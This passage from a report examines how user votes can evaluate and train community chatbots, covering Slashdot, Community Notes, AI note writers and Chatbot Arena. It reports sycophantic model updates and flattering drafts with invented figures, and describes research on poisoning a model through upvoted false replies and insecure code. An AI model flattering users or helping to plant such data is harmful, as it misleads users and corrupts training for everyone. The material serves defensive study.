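| Flattering, with an invented figure | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.79 |

At full weight, the flattering draft wins. At a weight of 0.2, votes can add at most 0.2 to a total, so they can only make up for a gap in accuracy smaller than that. For example, a flattering draft with an accuracy of 0.85 would score 1.04 and beat both accurate drafts.

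A minimum accuracy score closes that gap. If the software rejects every draft that scores below 0.9, votes only decide between the blunt draft and the clear one. The proposal by Han and colleagues to reward hearts only for helpful replies works the same way. But if the accuracy checker misses the invented figure, the flattering draft would still get through.

The check before release should therefore use evidence that was not used in training. For a community chatbot, experts could write 200 questions and agree on what each correct answer must contain. The set should include questions whose correct answers are unpopular, questions that contain a user's mistaken opinion, and questions that the library cannot answer. The operator would run the old and new models on every question and keep the old one if accuracy fell by more than an agreed amount, however good the votes were. With 200 questions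 and an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error is around 4 percentage points, so the test would catch a serious decline but could miss a slight one.

Someone who knows the subject should also read a sample of the new answers and have the authority to stop the release. People at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong, but the company had no rule letting their doubts outweigh good numbers. Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone has seen the votes.

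Small communities need these checks more than Meta does, because they can't learn much from a live test. Experts can mark 200 answers in a few days, but a live test at Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 replies would need about 230,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% change in hearts.

The operator should also run the same questions on any older version it might have to restore. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored a version from late March, which had gains in maths, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too.

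## Deployed systems that show or hide text by vote

Sites that show or hide text by vote need a rule for text that nobody has voted on yet. Forums usually show a new comment until people vote it down, while Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, hides a new note from the public until enough people vote it up. Researchers have studied the voting records of both kinds of site. In 2026, AI programs wrote many of the notes on X.

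### Slashdot's two thresholds

Slashdot is a technology news site whose users discuss each story in a comment thread. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) analysed two months of its logs from summer 2003, covering 489,948 comments and 293,608 votes. The study is old, but Slashdot also asked users to judge whether other people's votes were fair, and most voting records lack such judgements.

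Each comment had a score from −1 to +5. A registered user's comment normally started at +1 and an anonymous one at 0. Only users with a good record could vote, and they got five votes at a time to use within three days. A vote moved the score by one point and came with a reason, such as "Insightful" or "Troll".

By default, Slashdot showed readers a comment that opened a new thread if its score was at least +1, and a reply if its score was at least +4. Registered users' comments started at +1, so their opening comments were visible immediately but could be hidden by a single downvote, while their replies stayed hidden until they got three upvotes. Slashdot didn't delete comments, though, and any reader could lower the threshold or click to see the hidden replies.

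Reddit and Stack Overflow have hidden comments by rank instead, so a comment there could disappear without a single downvote.

Slashdot's voters hid comments faster than they promoted them. Half of the comments that voters pushed down to 0 or −1 got there within 28 minutes. The median time for comments that rose to +4 was 148 minutes, partly because reaching +4 took votes from two to five people. A typical story had half its comments by 174 minutes, and more than 40% of the comments that reached +4 got there after that.

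Slashdot gave votes only to users with a good record, but the users who reviewed those votes called downvotes fair only 77% of the time, compared with 94% for upvotes. The reviewers judged by the community's norms, so these figures don't show how many downvoted comments were accurate.

When at least two-thirds of reviewers called a downvote on Slashdot unfair, a later voter reversed it with an upvote in only 40% of cases. The chance of a reversal fell with the comment's score, from 57% at +4 to 25% at −1. Voters could use the same viewing thresholds as other readers, so many of them probably never saw the low-scoring comments. This supports the concern that wrong removals go uncorrected, even though Slashdot's hidden comments were only a click away.

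In Lampe and Resnick's figures, comments that started at +2 waited a median of 108 minutes for their first vote, while those that started at −1 waited 37 minutes. This contradicts their claim that comments with higher starting scores got their first vote sooner, which would be further evidence of neglect. The reversal rates are better evidence because they cover only votes that reviewers had called unfair.

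To fix this, they proposed a special view for voters that would keep showing any new or recently voted-on comment, whatever its score, until enough voters had seen it. If none of them changed the score, the software would treat their silence as agreement. A chatbot's operator could do the same with trusted members, hiding a downvoted answer only after, say, 20 of them had read it and none had objected to the low score.

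### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note becomes public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Until then, the note is hidden from the public, but contributors can still see it and give it the ratings it needs.

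X published the scoring formula when the programme was still called Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predict each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

The four parts are:

- μ, a constant for how favourable ratings are overall
- i(rater), for how generous this rater usually is
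- i(note), for how helpful people find this note beyond what the other parts explain
- f(rater) × f(note), which is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of a divide and negative when they are on opposite sides

The Community Notes software places raters on a scale according to how they have rated past notes, without any predefined sides. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that swapping plus and minus for everyone leaves the predictions unchanged, so a positive number doesn't stand for any particular political camp.

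The software chooses all these numbers together, minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that grows as each number moves away from zero. In the 2022 version, the penalty was 0.15 times the square of each constant, rater term or note term, and only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint number.

This difference makes the note term a bridging score, which is high only when people who usually disagree both rate the text as helpful. Suppose every rater of a note is at +1 on the scale, and their ratings are 0.8 higher than the constant and rater terms predict. A note term of 0.8 would account for this with a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096, while a note viewpoint of 0.8 would do so with a penalty of 0.03 × 0.8² = 0.019. The lowest total penalty comes from a mixture, with 0.67 in the viewpoint and 0.13 in the note term. If raters at −1 also like the note, the viewpoint can't account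 for their ratings, because the product of their viewpoint and the note's is negative, so the note term has to rise.

In 2022, a note became public if its note term was at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below was labelled "not helpful", and anything in between stayed hidden with the label "needs more ratings". X has since added more rules. According to its published ranking guide in March 2025, every note waits at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that it will lose its helpful status. The guide also includes a "not helpful" rule based on the upper confidence bound of a note's score, similar to the interval rule for removing answers discussed earlier. Another rule (X, 2025) sets a higher threshold for a note when people who would not be expected to call it incorrect do so unusually often.

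### An example with two answers

Take two invented answers to "Could AI cause human extinction?" on an AI-safety site. Sixteen raters are worried about AI and four are sceptical. The first answer is a forceful warning that every worried rater likes and every sceptic dislikes. The second sets out the evidence plainly, and three-quarters of each group like it:

| Answer | Worried raters who approve | Sceptics who approve | Net score | Note term |
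|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful warning | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | +12 | 0.30 |
| Plain account | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | +10 | 0.55 |

In the example, worried raters are at +1 and sceptics at −1, the constant is 0.2, and the rater terms are zero. If we ignore the penalties, which are small here, the note term is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.2. For the warning that is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.30, and for the plain account it is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. The warning has the higher net score, but its note term is below the 0.40 threshold, so only the plain account appears.

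The four sceptics have as much influence as the sixteen worried raters. If the sceptics hadn't voted, the penalties would have a large effect, and the note terms would be about 0.13 for the warning and 0.09 for the plain account. Neither note would appear, even though everyone who voted liked the warning.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula against X's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule. Republicans found the formula's notes more helpful than the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3. The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose between several formulas. In a later survey, the effect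 was 26%.

### Most notes never appear

Hiding Community Notes until people approve them keeps out most bad notes, but also many that nobody has properly judged. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), the team that runs the programme, report figures for June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, 10.4% were rated helpful, 9.0% were rated not helpful, and about 80% had no verdict.

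A note effectively needs about ten ratings to become public, and 54% of the notes labelled "needs more ratings" had fewer than that. Readers never saw these notes, but that isn't evidence that the notes were bad.

The share of notes that become public has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The paper warns that contributors may stop writing notes if most of theirs never become public. Notes that do become public can appear too late to be useful. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, says criticism of this slowness led X to start testing a new scoring method in November 2025.

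Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings closely follow the quality of notes once viewpoint is taken out. Their version of the formula multiplies the note term by a number that measures this for each rater. On busy notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard formula.

The formula has to estimate the quality of notes from everybody's ratings because there is no independent record of which notes are good. A specialist who correctly rejects notes that most people like would look like a poor rater and lose influence. An operator should check how the formula treats known experts before relying on it for a technical subject.

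### An AI writer that deletes its own notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. The largest of these programs is the Community Writer, which X's team runs under the same rules as everyone else. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became public, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that became public, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

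Votes guide every stage of an automated system that writes notes for Community Notes. One model, trained on past results, picks posts that are likely to get a successful note. The standard Grok language model and a version further trained on Community Notes data both draft notes for these posts. Another model predicts whether contributors will find a draft helpful and rejects weak ones.

Once a note is up for rating, the program checks its ratings every 60 seconds and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. It usually waits for five ratings, but it can act after three or four if it predicts failure with very high confidence. This is close to removal by downvote with a threshold of −3, which can easily hide a good answer by chance. It is more defensible here for two reasons.

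The deletion model uses how ratings divide between the two ends of the viewpoint scale and the middle, along with the reasons contributors select, such as poor sourcing. These provide more information than a net score. Three complaints about sources from people who usually disagree with each other are stronger evidence than three downvotes with no reason given.

The starting odds are also very different. Only about one in ten of the posts on which the program proposes a note ends up with a public one, so a note that gets a few poor ratings was already unlikely to be published. If 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, an answer is probably good before anyone rates it. And since the public hasn't yet seen a proposed note, readers lose only the chance of seeing it if it is wrongly deleted.

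But contributors can't see deleted notes either, so they can't correct the mistake. A mistaken deletion can also affect later notes, because one of the program's filters compares each draft with the 100 most recent notes that contributors rejected or the program deleted, and blocks drafts that repeat their faults. A good note deleted by mistake becomes one of the filter's examples of what not to write. X could estimate how often good notes are deleted by keeping a random sample of the notes marked for deletion and letting people finish rating them.

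Ratings also limit how much an AI program may write. X calculates a program's hit rate by subtracting the number of unhelpful notes from the number of helpful ones and dividing by the total. It leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict yet. A program with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500. Deleted notes still count in the total, so a program can't improve its record by deleting its failures.

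### Revising a note after poor ratings

Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes a feature, launched by X in February 2026, that rewrites text in response to bad ratings. When a contributor asks for a note on a post, an AI drafts one, and other contributors rate it or suggest improvements. The software then assesses whether a new version would be a meaningful improvement. It replaces a note rated not helpful quite readily, but changes a note that is already public only for a much stronger reason.

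De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied every one of these collaborative notes up to 5 May 2026. There were 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The table compares them with notes that a person or an AI program wrote alone over the same period:

| Type of note | Reached helpful status | Median number of raters | Average number of raters |
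|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 | 25.7 |
| AI-written | 14.1% | 12 | 33.1 |
| Human-written | 9.0% | 23 | 75.6 |

Counting each version of a collaborative note separately could explain some of the gap, since a note that succeeds on its third version also counts as two failures. But it can't explain most of the gap, because even if every successful version had been on a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have had a successful note.

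A shortage of raters is a more likely cause. The scoring software needs at least five ratings to score a note, and in practice a note needs about ten to become public. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, counting everyone who rated any version. But AI-written notes did better than human-written ones even though their median number of raters was about half as high, so other factors matter too.

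Revising a note makes the shortage worse, because X treats each new version as a new note with no ratings. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. De and colleagues suggest carrying the earlier ratings forward and using the people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's ratings would have changed. A chatbot that lets experts edit its answers would also have to decide whether to keep earlier votes. It should probably keep them if an edit only corrects a link, but discard them if the edit reverses the answer's conclusion.

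The posts with collaborative notes may also have been harder to check. No one had proposed an ordinary human or AI note on 76.5% of them. If other writers chose posts that were easy to check, that alone would raise their success rates. De and colleagues leave this question open. Collaborative notes did add coverage, because 65.9% of the posts where one became public had no other public note.

A separate field test shows how much such comparisons depend on which notes they include. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X. Fewer of its notes reached helpful status than human notes (13.07% against 18.02%), but fewer were also rated not helpful (1.12% against 4.13%). The AI tended to submit its notes later, which left less time to collect ratings, and X's formula penalises notes with few ratings.

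### Did the revisions help?

On average, the final version of a collaborative note had a higher note term than the first, and notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three. Many notes got worse before they improved.

Part of this improvement may be due to chance. Notes with low first scores are more likely to be revised, and some of those scores are low only because of who happened to rate the notes first. Those scores would tend to rise with new raters even without a revision. A fairer test would show some poorly rated notes to new raters without revising them, and compare their gains with those of the revised notes.

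The content of the suggestions better indicates which feedback is useful. About 40% of the 10,458 suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Almost half contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. An LLM judged that the next version incorporated 38% of the suggestions that criticised sources, 31% of those about wording or format, and only 1% of those that expressed personal values.

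De and colleagues also looked at 285 revisions that had used at least one suggestion. After adjusting for the starting score and the number of suggestions, revisions that drew on a challenge to a claim gained 0.085 more in their note term than other revisions, about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note needed in 2022. Revisions that drew on strongly partisan raters gained 0.034 less than others.

The participants were unusually committed. They had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated ordinary notes, and 83% had earned the right to write notes. They were also more polarised. A community that invites suggestions on its chatbot's answers should expect them to come mostly from its most active members.

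Revision still has a clear advantage over deletion, because a specific complaint can lead to a better answer for the next reader. It suits answers with a fault that someone can name. An answer that readers dislike because its conclusion is unwelcome should be protected from revision, since the easiest way to raise its score would be to soften the conclusion.

### Training writers to please both sides

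The Community Writer resembles a proposal made a year earlier. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, argued that AI should help write notes but only people should rate them. They also suggested using the ratings to train the AI writers, an approach they called reinforcement learning from community feedback.

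One proposal is to train a reward model to predict how several types of user would rate a note. The scoring formula would then be applied to these predicted ratings, and the resulting note term would be the reward. In the extinction example, a reward based on total approval would give a higher score to the forceful warning than to the plain account (80% to 75%), while one based on the note term would give a higher score to the plain account (0.55 to 0.30).

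This removes one incentive to flatter, because a writer can't succeed by pleasing only the larger group, but writers still have an incentive to sound convincing to everyone. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might write persuasive notes that are wrong and back them with what looks like solid evidence. Wen and colleagues saw this happen with a model trained on ordinary votes.

They name three other risks:

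- AI writers may settle on a bland style that offends nobody.
- Human writers may lose interest.
- The number of notes may grow faster than people can rate them.

To counter the first, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach. For the last, they suggest reusing notes that people have already approved when the same claim appears in another post. They also propose having one AI criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters can judge the note on more than how well it reads.

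The June 2026 figures are encouraging about workload, since the Community Writer accounted for a smaller share of ratings than of notes. People also still write notes. Of the posts with a public note, 30% had no AI proposal, although 42% had only AI notes, and nobody knows how many of those notes a person would otherwise have written.

The same figures don't show whether the notes are accurate, because an inaccurate note that raters on both sides believed would count as a success. Independent fact-checkers would need to review a sample of its public notes and compare their error rate with that of human-written notes.

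### Could a small community use bridging?

Most chatbots don't get enough votes to place raters on the viewpoint scale. To do this, Wojcik and colleagues used only notes that had received at least five ratings and people who had given at least ten. At MDN's voting rate, a chatbot user would have to read about 300 answers to cast ten votes.

The formula treats people with few ratings as neutral, because the penalties pull their position on the scale towards zero. Goyal and colleagues point out that this makes newcomers look like ideal judges. If the sixteen worried raters in the example had all been at zero, the viewpoint part couldn't have explained their approval, and the warning would have passed easily. Organised groups could exploit this with new accounts. X limits the problem by leaving out people with too few ratings, but a small site might have hardly any raters left if it did the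 same.

When one side is small, a few votes can change the outcome. In the example, each sceptic's vote moves the note term by 0.125. If two of the three sceptics who liked the plain account had voted the other way, its note term would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.30, and the account would have stayed hidden.

Bridging is also useful only if the main divide among voters is one the operator has reason to care about. On X, that divide is political, and a single scale works fairly well. Among users of a programming chatbot, it might be between beginners and experts. The formula would then favour answers that both groups like, and a correct technical answer that beginners can't follow would score poorly. Before using the scale to hide anything, an operator should read the answers at each end to see which divide it reflects.

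Even with many raters and a meaningful divide between them, agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Beginners and experts could both approve insecure code that runs without errors. Conversely, if 90% of worried raters and 20% of sceptics approve a true answer, its note term is 0.35, which is too low for it to be shown.

There is some evidence that Community Notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of those it examined were entirely accurate. That is a good result on a divisive subject, but the figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appeared.

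A chatbot also can't make someone wait for ten ratings before replying. It could answer immediately and use bridging only for the shared pages it keeps for common questions. An expert would first check several versions of a page against the sources, and the community would then vote on which of the accurate versions readers see.

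## Coordinated and malicious voting

Some people may vote to hide an accurate answer or to teach the chatbot something false. They have far more influence on a small site, where there are few honest votes to outweigh theirs.

### How few accounts it takes

To hide an answer at a threshold of −3, a group needs enough downvotes to cancel the answer's net score, plus three more. If four honest readers have voted, three for and one against, the score is +2 and five accounts can hide the answer. With 100 honest votes in the same proportions, the score is +50 and the group needs 53 accounts. On a site where most answers have fewer than five votes, seven accounts can hide most answers.

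If the group votes first, it needs only three accounts, however many readers would have approved the answer later. Even one or two early downvotes make an accidental removal much more likely. The table uses the earlier formula for unlimited voting and gives the chance that the score ever reaches −3:

| Hostile votes cast first | 70% of honest voters approve | 80% of honest voters approve |
|---|---|---|
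| 0 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

### Planting false knowledge with upvotes

Votes that feed into training can do wider damage, because they affect answers for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. The user prompted the model so that it would sometimes state a falsehood, and upvoted the replies that did. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with KTO.

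One falsehood was that the wag, an invented animal, exists. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

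The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 planted examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were planted, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception. In 60% of open-ended tests, the model wrote programs that skip the check on a server's certificate, the same flaw found in popular Stack Overflow answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already write than to teach it a new fact. Training with DPO also reduced the effect, to 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

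Adding honest votes gave little protection. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the planted examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary votes are about other subjects and don't counteract them. A small community has even less protection. At the voting rate MDN recorded, 1,000 answers receive about 33 votes, so someone who added 100 would supply three-quarters of the training data. The operator should therefore limit how many votes from one person can enter training.

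These were laboratory tests on small open models. They don't show that anyone has done this to a live chatbot, or that it would get past a company's safeguards.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, which should stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that software could pick out a chosen model's replies with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the site's records of about 1.7 million votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 dishonest votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model by four places took only 381, partly because that model had far fewer honest votes. The site's operators said they knew of no real attempts.

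Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that attackers can also raise a model's rank by voting on other models. The Bradley-Terry formula calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two rivals can change a third model's rank. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 dishonest votes, an attacker who used every comparison raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who used only comparisons that included it. Some rankings are fragile even without dishonest votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank highest.

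In simulations on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of dishonest votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the total. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total. If the same share were enough in a community's A/B test with 1,000 votes, 20 dishonest votes could change the result.

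Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by up to 15 places without any false votes, by adding more comparisons in a language in which the chosen model did well. When they grouped prompts by features such as creativity or maths instead, the largest gain was 14 places. Voters could skew an A/B test in the same way by asking only questions that suit the version they prefer. The operator can make this harder by sorting questions by language and subject and giving each category a fixed weight, however many votes it gets.

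### Biased raters in Community Notes

The bridging score makes one-sided voting less effective, but it doesn't stop people from voting dishonestly. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran simulated ratings through X's published code. Even when all the raters were honest, the software failed to publish around 40% or more of helpful notes in most conditions. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of them, even though these raters weren't coordinating.

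X's software tries to filter out bad raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This worked while there were few bad raters. When they made up about 12% of raters, they changed so many verdicts that their own ratings looked accurate. In a community with 25 regular voters, 12% is three people.

Raters who marked down only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every one of those notes, and the other side's notes were hardly affected. When the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their own views, a malicious group as small as 5% of all raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

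In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite danger, that a group could get a poor note published. The team, from Stanford University and X, added simulated ratings to real records. Accounts controlled by one group could appear to hold opposing views and then agree on a note. Fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. The estimated cost was about $30 a note, nearly all of it for maintaining the accounts. The test covered only the core formula, not X's other safeguards.

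Evidence from the live system is harder to interpret. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 published notes later disappeared. Once a note was public, people who usually disagreed with its writer rated it more harshly. They gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around publication, but leaving out their later ratings raised the scores of the notes that had disappeared. However, leaving out critics' ratings would probably raise a note's score even if the critics were right. The data also can't distinguish a coordinated campaign from honest disagreement.

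### An early way to identify trolls

Meta studied how to tell helpful users from trolls when it was preparing to train its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on conversations with the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on users' labels to recognise unsafe messages. In the main test, half the simulated users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

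The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They repeated this for every part. A user whose labels often disagreed with the predictions was probably a troll. The best method removed the worst users completely, then removed single doubtful labels from everyone else:

| What the researchers removed | Error rate of the final model |
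|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| Doubtful labels, judged one at a time | 19% |
| Whole users only | 23% |
| The worst users, then doubtful labels from the rest | 12% |
| Every wrong label, using the true answers | 8% |

Removing whole users did worse than judging each label because it also threw away those users' correct labels. The combined method raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and labeled them safe.

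Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. It scores each message as

trust = α × (score of this message) + (1 − α) × (average score of the user's other messages)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a message that scores 0.6 gets 0.4 if the user's other messages average 0.2, but 0.75 if they average 0.9. This identified poor messages better than judging each one alone. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that Meta planned to use such methods to filter its future training data.

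The models involved are old, but a person's voting record is still useful evidence when a single vote is ambiguous. However, the simulated users supplied about ten labels each, while many visitors to a small chatbot vote at most once.

### Making dishonest votes more expensive

Hiding an answer takes only three downvotes, so three people spending ten seconds on each vote could hide 1,000 answers, most of a small site's library, in under three hours. A limit of ten votes a day per person would stretch this to 100 days, which gives the operator time to notice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists similar limits among Chatbot Arena's safeguards, along with checks for bots. But a daily limit doesn't protect any single answer, since three people can still hide it with one vote each.

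The operator could also count votes only from accounts that are at least, say, 30 days old. This stops people who create several accounts to win one argument, but not a group willing to wait. It also excludes newcomers, the people a beginners' chatbot is for. A compromise is to let newcomers vote on whether an answer was clear, but not on whether to remove it.

A sudden burst of votes is another warning sign. If an answer normally gets one vote a month, the chance that three independent votes arrive in a given hour is less than one in a billion. The votes almost certainly have a common cause, but it may be innocent, such as a link on a forum. The software should therefore pause removal and alert a person instead of discarding the votes. Groups can avoid this check by spreading out their votes. Checks for accounts that repeatedly vote together may also flag three specialists who read the same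 material and rightly agree.

A delay gives others time to respond before an answer disappears. But on a small site, waiting may bring in no more votes. At MDN's rate, an answer read ten times a day gets about one vote every three days. The software should therefore send the answer to someone to check during a two-day delay, except on dangerous subjects, where it should still hide the answer first.

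X now also compares a note's overall score with its score among people the software asked to rate it, and withholds the note if the two differ too much. Selvam and colleagues calculate that asking a random 1% of raters would multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs by 100.

A small community could ask ten members at random before removing an answer. If five of its 100 members were hostile, the chance that the ten would include three or more of them is 0.7%. With open voting, those five could hide any answer with a score of +2 or lower. However, random selection requires members to respond when asked, and the protection weakens if only the hostile ones do.

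### Giving some votes more weight

An operator can also weight votes by how often each voter has agreed with experts. If a voter agrees with them a share a of the time, a suitable weight is

weight = log [a/(1 − a)]

If voters make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on good and bad answers, the right weight for a person's vote is the natural log of the odds that they agree with the experts. Someone who agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone who agrees 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who does no better than chance gets 0. One vote from the first person therefore outweighs five from people like the second.

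A record of three agreements in three checks would give an infinite weight. The operator can avoid this by adding one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to every record, which makes the share of agreements 4/5 and the weight 1.39. A new account then starts with a share of 1/2 and a weight of 0, so creating more accounts adds no voting weight. The minimum weight should also be 0, because the formula would otherwise count downvotes as upvotes when they come from an account that disagrees more often than it agrees.

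Comparing voters' judgments with experts' avoids the weakness in X's filter, where bad raters could change the verdicts used to judge them. But experts have to check enough answers to give each regular voter a track record. An attacker can also vote honestly until their votes carry a high weight, so the operator should cap each voter's weight.

EigenKarma passes trust through a network of endorsements instead. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for the AI-safety community, made a prototype and were testing it in a few communities in early 2023. When a user upvotes someone, EigenKarma treats the upvote as a small sign of trust in that person and passes some of that trust on to the people that person has upvoted. Each reader sees a karma score based only on votes from people in their own network, so upvotes from strangers don't change it, however many there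 are.

A simplified version shows why fake accounts gain so little. Suppose each person passes on half of the trust they receive, divided among the people they endorse. If a trusted member mistakenly gives 0.1 units of trust to a fake account, that account can pass on 0.05 to other fakes, which can pass on 0.025, and so on. The fake accounts' combined trust never exceeds 0.2, whether there are 10 of them or 10,000.

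This design would need some changes to work for a chatbot. All the chatbot's answers have the same author, so members would have to endorse one another, perhaps through their votes on forum posts. A shared page also needs one decision for all readers, so the operator has to choose whose network counts. The design also raises a privacy problem, because in the prototype someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted.

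### Insiders and justified dissent

Early critics of EigenKarma worried about gatekeeping and groupthink, since nobody trusts a newcomer yet. Weighting votes by members' agreement with experts has a similar problem. If the experts share a mistaken view about when advanced AI will arrive, a member who correctly downvotes answers that repeat it will lose influence, while members who share the mistake will keep theirs.

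One reply is that groupthink exists with or without a trust system. Another is that EigenKarma lets readers choose whom to trust, so no single group controls what everybody sees. The second reply works for personal feeds, but not for a chatbot that shows everyone the same page.

A better approach is to limit what the weights control. The operator can base them only on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a reply describes a paper correctly, and leave out forecasts and disputed opinions. If the weights affect only removal, a newcomer with no weight can't hide an answer but can still report a mistake in it. An expert should read every specific complaint, whatever the sender's weight, because otherwise wrong answers that insiders like would stay up.

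The operator can also test whether the weights are fair. A reviewer from outside the community could check two samples of downvoted answers, one downvoted only by low-weight members and the other only by high-weight members, without knowing which is which. If both samples contain about the same share of wrong answers, the low-weight members' downvotes are as reliable as the high-weight members' and should count equally.
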